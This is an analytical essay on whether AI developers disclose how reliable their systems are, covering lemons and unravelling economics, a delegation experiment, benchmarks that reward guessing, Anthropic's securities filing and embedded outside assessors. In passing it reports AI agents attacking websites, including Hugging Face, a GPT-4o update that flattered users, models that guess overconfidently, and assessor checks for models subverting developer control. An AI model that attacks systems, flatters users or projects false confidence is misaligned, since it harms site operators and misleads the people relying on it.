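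In the closest experimental evidence, Zhou and colleagues found that examples of AI failures lowered trust. A real incident is more vivid than a made-up example and could lower trust more. But customers could dismiss an internal model that attacked a website during a test as unlike anything they use.

### What carries over from aviation and medicine

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential program through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names and alerts people who can fix the problems. The program is a good argument for collecting reports of AI incidents, including those that harmed nobody, and for protecting the people who report them. But it's weak evidence that publishing incidents helps users judge an AI system. Passengers can benefit from the reports without reading them because they don't fly the plane,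 whereas an AI user has to decide which answers to check. Aviation authorities also know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accident rates.

Drug safety has more in common with AI. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects but cautions against using them to calculate how often they occur, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug. Publicity can also prompt more reports. The same could happen with AI incidents when researchers who have found agents on one website look for them on others.

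Medicine also offers evidence on whether public information reaches the people it's for. Pennsylvania published a guide that compared death rates among heart surgeons' and hospitals' patients with the rates expected for those patients. In *Use of Public Performance Reports*, Schneider and Epstein (1998) surveyed people who had recently had heart surgery there. Only 12% had known about the guide before their operation, and fewer than 1% knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had a moderate or major effect on their choice. Many of these patients had little time to choose. AI incidents also get far more press coverage than the guide did, so more users have probably heard of them. But a list of incidents doesn't give AI users anything comparable to the guide's adjusted death rate for the operation a patient needed.

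## Why a developer might disclose or withhold what it knows

Documentation, warnings and incident reports contain only what a developer chooses or is legally required to release. Economists have two well-known arguments about that choice, with opposite conclusions. In one, buyers can't tell good products from bad, and the good ones leave the market. In the other, sellers can prove how good their products are, and all but the worst do so. In the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) explains that the outcome depends on whether sellers can credibly disclose quality and how much disclosure costs them.

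### How bad products drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars. Owners know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality of the cars on offer is then p/2, so buyers value them at 0.75p on average, which is less than the price. As a result, no cars sell, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

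The same can happen with AI systems. Suppose five developers offer systems that are right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on the same task. Buyers pay $1 for each percentage point of reliability they expect, and serving a customer costs each developer 90% of what its system is worth. Buyers who can't tell the systems apart expect the average reliability, 70%, and pay $70 for any of them. The two best systems cost $81 and $72 to run, so their developers withdraw. The average reliability of the other three is 60%, so the price falls to $60, and the developer of the 70% system, which costs $63 to run, withdraws too. Only the two worst systems remain, and buyers pay $55 for either.

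Running costs may not follow reliability this closely. If every system cost $40 per customer to run, all five developers would stay in the market at a price of $70. But they would have little reason to improve their systems, because the returns to quality, as Akerlof points out, go mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that raised its reliability from 70% to 80% would raise the average by 2 points, and so earn only $2 more per customer for an improvement worth $10.

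### How silence can reveal quality

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made the opposite argument. Both assume that a seller knows the quality of its product, that buyers know it does, and that the seller can prove any true claim for free but can't make false ones. They also assume that buyers consider why a seller might keep quiet.

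Ignoring running costs, the same five systems would each sell for $70 if no developer disclosed anything. The developer of the 90% system can get $90 by proving its reliability, so that developer discloses. Buyers then know that any system whose developer stays silent is one of the other four, which average 65%. The table applies the same reasoning to the remaining systems.

| Reliability of the best silent system | Price if its developer stays silent | Price if its developer discloses |
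|---|---|---|
| 90% | $70 | $90 |
| 80% | $65 | $80 |
| 70% | $60 | $70 |
| 60% | $55 | $60 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 |

Every developer except the one with the worst system has something to gain by disclosing, so buyers can infer that a developer that stays silent has the worst system. Economists call this unravelling. If it runs to completion, buyers' confidence in each system equals its true reliability and there is no confidence gap.

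Buyers can also reach this result in one step. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes of apples who can label each box. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They can also infer that an unlabeled box is empty. This reasoning works even with a single seller that buyers have never dealt with before. That matters for new products, which often have only one seller and are unfamiliar to buyers. Grossman concludes that a law requiring disclosure has no benefit when disclosure is free, but advises extreme caution about applying this conclusion when disclosure is costly.

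### When the argument fails

Suppose that proving a system's reliability costs its developer $6 per customer. The developers of the three best systems still disclose, because they keep $84, $74 and $64 after that cost, more than they would get by staying silent. The developer of the 60% system would keep $54 after disclosing but can get $55 by staying silent. The developers of the two worst systems therefore stay silent, and buyers underestimate the 60% system by 5 points and overestimate the worst one by 5.

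When n developers are silent and their systems are 10 points apart, the one with the best system gains 5(n − 1) dollars by disclosing. A disclosure cost of $12 would therefore keep three of the five developers silent, and any cost above $20 would keep all five silent.

Disclosure costs can also bring back the lemons problem. In one of Autor's examples, paintings are worth between nothing and $100,000 to their owners, and buyers value each painting 50% more than its owner does. An appraisal costs $5,000, so only paintings worth at least $10,000 to their owners are worth appraising, and the cheaper ones don't sell. A small developer that can't afford an audit could be in the same position, however good its system is.

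Unravelling also fails if buyers misinterpret silence. If they assume that a silent system is average, the developers of the 50% and 60% systems gain $20 and $10 per customer by disclosing nothing. These developers know the true figures, so the confidence gaps are −20 and −10 points. The developers of the two best systems still disclose, and the developer of the middle system gets $70 either way.

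In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, participants played a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

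Even buyers who reason perfectly can't infer the worst from silence if the developer might not know the answer. Suppose each of the five developers has a 50% chance of having tested its system on the buyer's task, and one that hasn't can't prove it. On average, 2.5 developers are silent because they have no results. If those with results of 50% or 60% also stay silent, the average reliability of a silent system is

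$$\frac{2.5\times 70+0.5\times 50+0.5\times 60}{3.5}\approx 65.7.$$

A developer that knows its system is right 60% of the time does better by withholding that result, so that buyers can't tell its system from untested ones, while a developer whose system is right 70% of the time does better by disclosing. Developers withhold the two worst results even though disclosure is free and no buyer is naive.

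If nobody can check claims, unravelling never starts. Every developer would claim 90%, so buyers would ignore the claims and all five systems would sell for $70. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim patients can't verify.

A warranty can replace proof in some of these cases. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a user and a wrong one nothing. A developer that charges $1 per answer and refunds every wrong one earns an average of 90 cents per answer if its system is right 90% of the time, and 50 cents if it is right half the time. Users don't need to know how reliable the system is because they never pay for a wrong answer. This works only if the developer and the user can agree on which answers are wrong, and if users can't cause errors, for example by writing vague requests. A $1 refund also doesn't compensate someone who lost $1,000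 by acting on a wrong answer. Grossman was surprised that sellers in general didn't offer warranties more often.

Disclosure can be incomplete even when every published figure is true and buyers can check it. Milgrom shows that if buyers can take in only k facts about a product, a seller may report the k most favourable. Suppose one AI system scores 95%, 92%, 90%, 60%, 50% and 45% on six kinds of task, and another scores 90%, 88%, 86%, 84%, 82% and 80%. If each developer publishes its three best scores, the first system appears to average 92% and the second 88%, but their averages across all six kinds of task are 72% and 85%.

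The buyers in Milgrom's model expect a seller to publish only its best scores, so they assume that every unpublished score is no better than the worst published one. This assumption has limited value here, because if the worst published score is 90%, an unpublished one could be 89% or 45%. In Milgrom's model, all the facts are evidence of a single underlying quality, so buyers can still infer something about the rest from a seller's best results. They can infer less when an AI system is good at contracts and bad at arithmetic.

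### Which premises hold for AI systems

Buyers can't assume that a developer has results for their own task. The developer of the legal chatbot, for example, might never have tested it on one town's rent rules, so its silence about them would be only weak evidence of a bad result. Buyers have more reason to be suspicious when a developer says nothing about a common task that it has surely tested, such as summarising documents.

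The cost of disclosure per user depends on how many people care about a task. Suppose that writing and grading a test of local rent rules costs $50,000. That is 5 cents each for a million customers, but $100 each for 500 advisers at tenants' charities. Developers have to pay again when they release a new model, because the old result may no longer apply. Cost is therefore a reasonable excuse for not disclosing performance on rare uses, but a poor one for popular uses.

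Outsiders can verify some claims by running a public test on the released model. They can't verify a test result if the developer keeps the questions and grades private, as Thomson Reuters did with its internal tests.

Buyers also need to know what to ask. Grossman acknowledges that a disclosure law may help when a product, such as a house, could have so many defects that buyers don't know which to ask about. A law can make the seller disclose known defects, which is cheaper than having it certify that everything else works. A general-purpose chatbot has at least as many possible defects as a house, so this is a good argument for requiring developers to disclose known weaknesses.

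Grossman also warns that under broad disclosure laws, sellers who fear being sued over an omission may disclose so much that buyers can't find the important facts. A developer could likewise bury a serious weakness in a long system card without withholding anything.

Few users notice what a developer leaves out, and low transparency scores are common, so silence doesn't make any one company stand out. Business customers can ask for results on a specific task, so they can more easily treat a refusal as a bad sign. The unravelling argument is therefore more plausible for large customers with well-defined tasks than for individuals using a general chatbot.

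Full voluntary disclosure isn't the norm in other industries either. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), treats why unravelling doesn't lead sellers to disclose as one of three main theoretical issues.

### An experimental market for good and bad AI

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. The 330 participants, recruited through Prolific, each made 30 decisions, ten on each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and judging whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right and earned a small bonus if it was.

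Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems, and after every decision the researchers replaced it with a new pool that had the same mix. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score of about 65% or 90% for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in tests despite poor training data. A low score therefore proved that a system was bad, but a high score only made it more likely to be good. Each of the six combinations of pool and information had 50 participants. A seventh group of 30 people chose from a pool with nine bad systems and saw both accuracy and data quality, which was enough to identify every good system.

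The researchers compared participants with someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a share λ of the systems is bad, the probability that a system with a high accuracy score is good is

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{high score})=\frac{1-\lambda}{(1-\lambda)+\lambda/3}.$$

With six bad systems, this rises from two in five without the score to two in three with it. The table shows how often delegated decisions would be right if people made the best use of what they saw.

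| Bad systems in the pool | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% | Not tested |
| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% | Not tested |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90.0% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time. Someone of average ability who wanted to earn as much as possible should therefore always delegate when the figure in the table is above 55% and never when it is below. (The payoffs printed in the paper don't all match its stated accuracy rates, but they lead to the same choices.)

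Participants adjusted in the right direction, but far too little to match this pattern. Across the groups that saw only names and those that saw accuracy, they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and these beliefs didn't improve significantly over time.

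Showing accuracy didn't change how often people delegated, but it did help them choose better systems.

| Bad systems in the pool | Reduction in the odds of choosing a bad system | Extra right decisions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 91% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 55% | 0.3 (could be due to chance) |

When six systems were bad, people who saw accuracy scores still chose a bad one about 15 percentage points more often than they needed to. The paper reports an excess of 55 points when nine were bad, but this can't be right. Even someone who always picked a high score would get a bad system 75% of the time, so the excess could be at most 25 points.

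With full disclosure, participants almost never chose bad systems and made about three more right decisions out of ten than when they saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, though they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Their average loss of 147 coins, at 30 coins per right decision, suggests they were right on only about half of the decisions they kept. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Willingness to take risks didn't explain how often people delegated.

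The experiment had no real developers, but its results suggest what incentives they would face. When people saw only the names of one good system and nine bad ones, they delegated about a third of their decisions and chose systems more or less at random, so the good system received about 3% of all decisions. With full disclosure it received almost 58%, so its developer would have had a very strong reason to disclose everything. A developer whose bad system scored well in tests would have preferred to disclose accuracy alone, because buyers who ruled out low-scoring systems would then choose among four systems, three of them bad, instead of all ten.

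The experiment probably exaggerates how much disclosure matters. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions does worse than a coin flip, and much worse than most products on sale. Real systems' performance also varies by task, so no label could identify one that is good for everyone. Prices were fixed and the researchers decided what to disclose, so the experiment tests how buyers respond to information but not whether sellers would volunteer it. Erlei and colleagues cite research on food labels that is closer to that question, which found that makers of healthier products tended to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often didn't.

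### Underconfident and overconfident users

A developer's reason to disclose depends on whether users overestimate or underestimate its system. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time but users expect 60%. At $1 per percentage point, the developer loses $20 per customer, so it should be willing to pay up to $20 per customer to prove the true figure. It may not recover all of the lost business, since the fully informed participants in the experiment still kept 42% of their decisions. But in this case the developer and its users both want users to learn the true figure.

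If users expect 95% from the same system, the developer will lose sales by telling them the truth. Overconfident users may also use the system more. This raises revenue if they pay for each request, but with a flat subscription it mainly raises the cost of serving them. The main check on the developer is how users react when they discover the errors. Akerlof notes that a brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes a long-standing view among economists that reputations and brand names give companies a reason to keep their promises even when nobody else enforces them.

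Whether that threat is strong enough depends on how quickly users notice errors. If n people subscribe at a price of p per month and a share h of those remaining leave each month, the total revenue over time is

$$\text{revenue}=\frac{pn}{h}.$$

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. If the developer stays silent, 1,000 people subscribe, but 10% of those remaining leave each month as they discover that the system is worse than they thought. Total revenue is $200,000. If the developer publishes the true figure, only 600 people subscribe, but they know what to expect, so only 2% leave each month. Total revenue is $600,000.

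In this example, honesty eventually earns three times as much as silence, but silence is ahead for the first 15 months, so a company that needs to impress investors this year might still choose it. Frequent releases could also weaken the penalty for silence, because users disappointed by one model may hope the next has fixed the problem.

Silence can remain more profitable than disclosure indefinitely when users rarely notice errors. If only 3% of the overconfident users left each month, silence would earn about $667,000 in total, compared with $600,000 from disclosure. The developer would then have a financial reason to disclose only if each departing user also cost it more than about $67 in complaints, refunds or legal claims. A developer's concern for its reputation therefore protects users least when they can't tell that an answer is wrong, which is also when they most need to know how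 reliable the system is. Users may discover bad code as soon as it crashes but not discover bad pension advice for 20 years.

A developer also doesn't bear the full cost of misleading its users. Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of the people cheated and the honest business it drives away. Someone misled by one chatbot may stop trusting all of them and warn friends who use other products. If such distrust spreads evenly across the industry, a developer with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth of the lost sales.

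## What developers' conduct shows about their incentives

A developer can earn more when users overestimate its system, at least until they notice the errors. Critics of AI companies often also claim that this gain affects how developers behave, or that developers mislead users on purpose. The three claims need different evidence. Sales and cancellation records could show that a developer gains. To show that the gain affects its conduct, someone would have to find that it behaves differently when candour would lose it more money. Intent is harder still to establish, because it requires evidence that people inside the company did not believe their public claims when they made them.

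A company can also mislead users without meaning to. If it trains its models to top a ranking that rewards guessing, the models may express more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors and persist because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

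Some of a language model's errors come from the first stage of training, when it learns to imitate a large body of text, and not from anyone's incentives. Facts such as people's birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Under certain assumptions, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

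Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so always guessing gives the best expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, although its marking scheme may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented details.

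They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with confidence p, the expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if p exceeds t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

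The penalty can match how bad an error is for a particular user. In the earlier example, a wrong action was five times as bad as a check, so the user's threshold was 80%. Compared with checking, a right answer saves that user one check, and a wrong one sets them back by the equivalent of four. Those are the scores at t = 0.8. A system's total score is then the net number of checks it saves someone who accepts every answer it gives and looks up the questions it doesn't answer.

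OpenAI's post about the paper compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The last two columns of the table show those results per 100 questions with the proposed penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

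The older model scores two points higher if only right answers count, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Applying either penalty puts the newer model ahead.

A model that never answered would have scored zero and beaten both, so a test can also reward models too much for not answering. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some of the company's models got a perfect score of 0 on a test of social bias because they weren't answering the questions. The score made staff optimistic until a colleague asked whether the models were answering at all.

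Some tests have changed since 2025. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for each wrong answer, as the proposed rule does at t = 0.5. Only three of the models tested scored above zero. The company later added the test to its overall index, so wrong guesses now lower a model's score in at least one prominent ranking.

Where rankings still count only right answers, a developer that teaches its model to admit ignorance can fall behind rivals that don't. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change, and think that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't be enough. They show that developers have an incentive to train models to guess, but not how much of the guessing results from it. OpenAI accepted a two-point drop in accuracy in its newer model in exchange for far fewer errors, so the incentive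 isn't decisive. OpenAI also publicised its researchers' criticism of the tests, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the problem.

### Whether users reward confidence

Better tests would achieve little if customers preferred a chatbot that always has an answer, and some evidence suggests they do. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined human preference data that developers use to train chatbots and found a bias against responses that expressed uncertainty. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system.

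Such preferences can directly affect how a company judges its models. In 2023, Anthropic relied mainly on a human evaluation in which crowdworkers talked with two models and chose the more helpful response. Suppose raters can check 30% of answers and reject every error they find, but prefer a confident answer 80% of the time when they can't check. An invented answer would then beat an honest "I don't know" in 56% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8). A developer that followed the majority preference would train its model to invent answers.

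OpenAI made a related mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days. Flattery differs from false confidence, but the case is good evidence that user approval can outweigh expert advice in product decisions. It reveals little about intent, since OpenAI reversed the decision and published its reasons.

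These preferences all come from people who had just read an answer and might not yet have discovered that it was wrong. Finding out whether overconfidence is profitable would require an experiment that only developers can run, in which some subscribers get a version that answers "I don't know" more often and the developer compares their renewal rate after a year with that of other subscribers.

### What Anthropic tells users, customers and investors

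A developer that warned investors about errors but hid them from users would be hard to defend. Readers can check whether Anthropic did this by comparing what it tells users with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

The Claude app displays a short line saying that Claude can make mistakes and asking users to double-check its responses. The terms of service are more specific. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, the version of 5 May 2026 warns that outputs may be inaccurate "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". This warning is consistent with what Steyvers and colleagues found about long explanations, but the people who most need it are unlikely to look for it in the terms of service.

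Business customers take on more of the responsibility. Anthropic's standard commercial terms, at least in their 2025 version, left customers to decide when a person should review outputs and required them to tell their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. In its terms for schools, Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for features that other companies supply through its services.

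Investors get much more to read about risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%. In the filing of SpaceX, which also develops AI, they filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%. Anthropic's list includes losing key staff, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act harmfully on their own. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

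Anthropic warns all three audiences that its models can fail, so these documents don't contradict one another. The length of the list of risks in the securities filing is weak evidence of how worried the company is. American securities law makes a company liable if it leaves out a material risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to include too much.

Risk factors usually describe what could go wrong but not how often it happens. An investor could read 93 pages of them and still not know whether Claude summarises 80% or 99% of rental contracts correctly. Warnings about catastrophe may even make a product sound more capable. Someone who reads that AI could take harmful actions "independently and at scale" might reasonably conclude that it can handle routine tasks such as preparing a tax return.

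Anthropic's marketing is also compatible with its warnings, since most of it compares Claude with other models. For example, the company launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the best model in the world for coding. But the warning in the app doesn't mention any tasks that Claude does badly, so a user who believed both would trust Claude's code more without knowing which tasks to trust it less on.

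Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic devotes far less space to risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Such a document would help users decide what to check only if it gave failure rates for tasks they recognise, rather than another long list of possible risks.

One case allows a closer comparison of what Anthropic believed and what it published. In a public report in August 2026, the company stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the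 true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's main indicators.

The public statement, which concerned the speed of research rather than the reliability of a product, matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out its doubts. That omission is a much smaller fault than publishing something Anthropic believed to be false. Still, a claim about intent needs this kind of evidence, and outsiders have very little of it.

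### Regulators and accuracy claims

Developers take on almost no legal risk by warning generally that a system makes mistakes, but they do take on risk by advertising a specific accuracy figure. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, because the detector suited only academic writing. As with the tenants' adviser, how far customers could rely on the tool depended largely on the task they had in mind.

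In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, a figure the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures.

A severe error rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is very hard to verify. If a developer checks n outputs and finds no severe error, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

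Companies can also face regulatory action for not testing at all. DoNotPay, which marketed its chatbot as a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's.

These cases show that some companies exaggerate, probably to increase sales. They are weak evidence about the largest developers, because all three companies were small and made unusually specific claims. They also show how enforcement can discourage developers from publishing figures. A developer that advertises 98% accuracy but achieves 90% may face regulatory action, while publishing no figure is fairly safe. An honest developer with an uncertain estimate may therefore prefer to say only that its system can make mistakes.

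### Outside assessors inside the companies

However, some developers have disclosed information that could lower confidence in their systems. Anthropic published its staff's modest estimates of how much they could delegate to Claude, and OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded 25% of the time on one kind of work. Both companies have also begun to let outsiders examine internal evidence.

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes the main terms: six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

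OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Three of the agreements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can remove from a report | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
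| What the assessor can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms also limit what outside evaluators can publish. The nonprofit Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report. Many of the 2026 incidents involved such models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

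*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give it time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But for a report about how a model behaves, a three-month delay could mean that users have moved to the next model before the report comes out.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that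 it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed some of those ties. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent assessors.

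METR's record suggests that its ties to Anthropic haven't stopped it from criticizing the company. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on private material from Anthropic, concluded that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic then gave METR more access, although a company that only wanted praise would have had good reason to end the relationship.

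Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced its narrow categories, but for this assessment the company could redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted heavily and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but outsiders could not check most of its reasoning.

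These programmes concern different failures from the ones most users meet. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Neither will measure how often ChatGPT misreads a contract, for example. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands, which would benefit users only indirectly.

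A developer could also admit assessors out of self-interest. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and public concern had grown, when the company had more reason than usual to reassure people. The promise is therefore good evidence that incentives affect what developers do, in this case by making them more open. That openness may shrink if the public loses interest.

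### Innocent explanations for silence

Large developers' transparency scores fell in 2025. According to the unravelling argument, silence is a sign of bad results, but developers also have other reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold a method for defeating safeguards or a description of a model's architecture. They don't explain why a company would withhold its model's success rate at summarising rental contracts. That figure might interest a competitor, but it would be of little use to malicious actors.

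The time that testing takes and the difficulty of doing it well are better explanations. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that one of its best engineers needed a full week just to set up a test of social bias, which eight people had spent about two person-years developing. On a popular multiple-choice exam, a trivial change such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A) could shift accuracy by about 5%. An outside group's standard tests gave misleading results for Claude because they didn't use the text format that Anthropic had trained it on.

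Real use is harder to measure than an exam because it has no answer key. A developer might honestly not know how often its chatbot gives good advice about a rash. But for common tasks it can grade a sample, and an estimate accurate to within five percentage points would still let users tell a system that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. In 2023, Anthropic was already using models to write test questions in minutes, with people checking them, so a rough estimate probably takes less work than it used to.

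A developer's failure to publish success rates for common tasks is, by itself, weak evidence that it is hiding bad results, because developers with nothing to hide also leave them unpublished. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer is hiding bad results. If 90% of developers with bad results to hide publish no success rates, and 80% of other developers don't either, then learning that this developer publishes none should raise the reader's estimate only to 53%.

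Assessors with access to internal test results could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a developer has tested its chatbot on 40 common tasks and published ten of the results, with an average success rate of 92%. If the other 30 average 91%, cost, secrecy or indifference would be enough to explain the omissions. If they average 70%, the developer probably favored good results when choosing what to publish, and its internal messages might show whether anyone did so deliberately.
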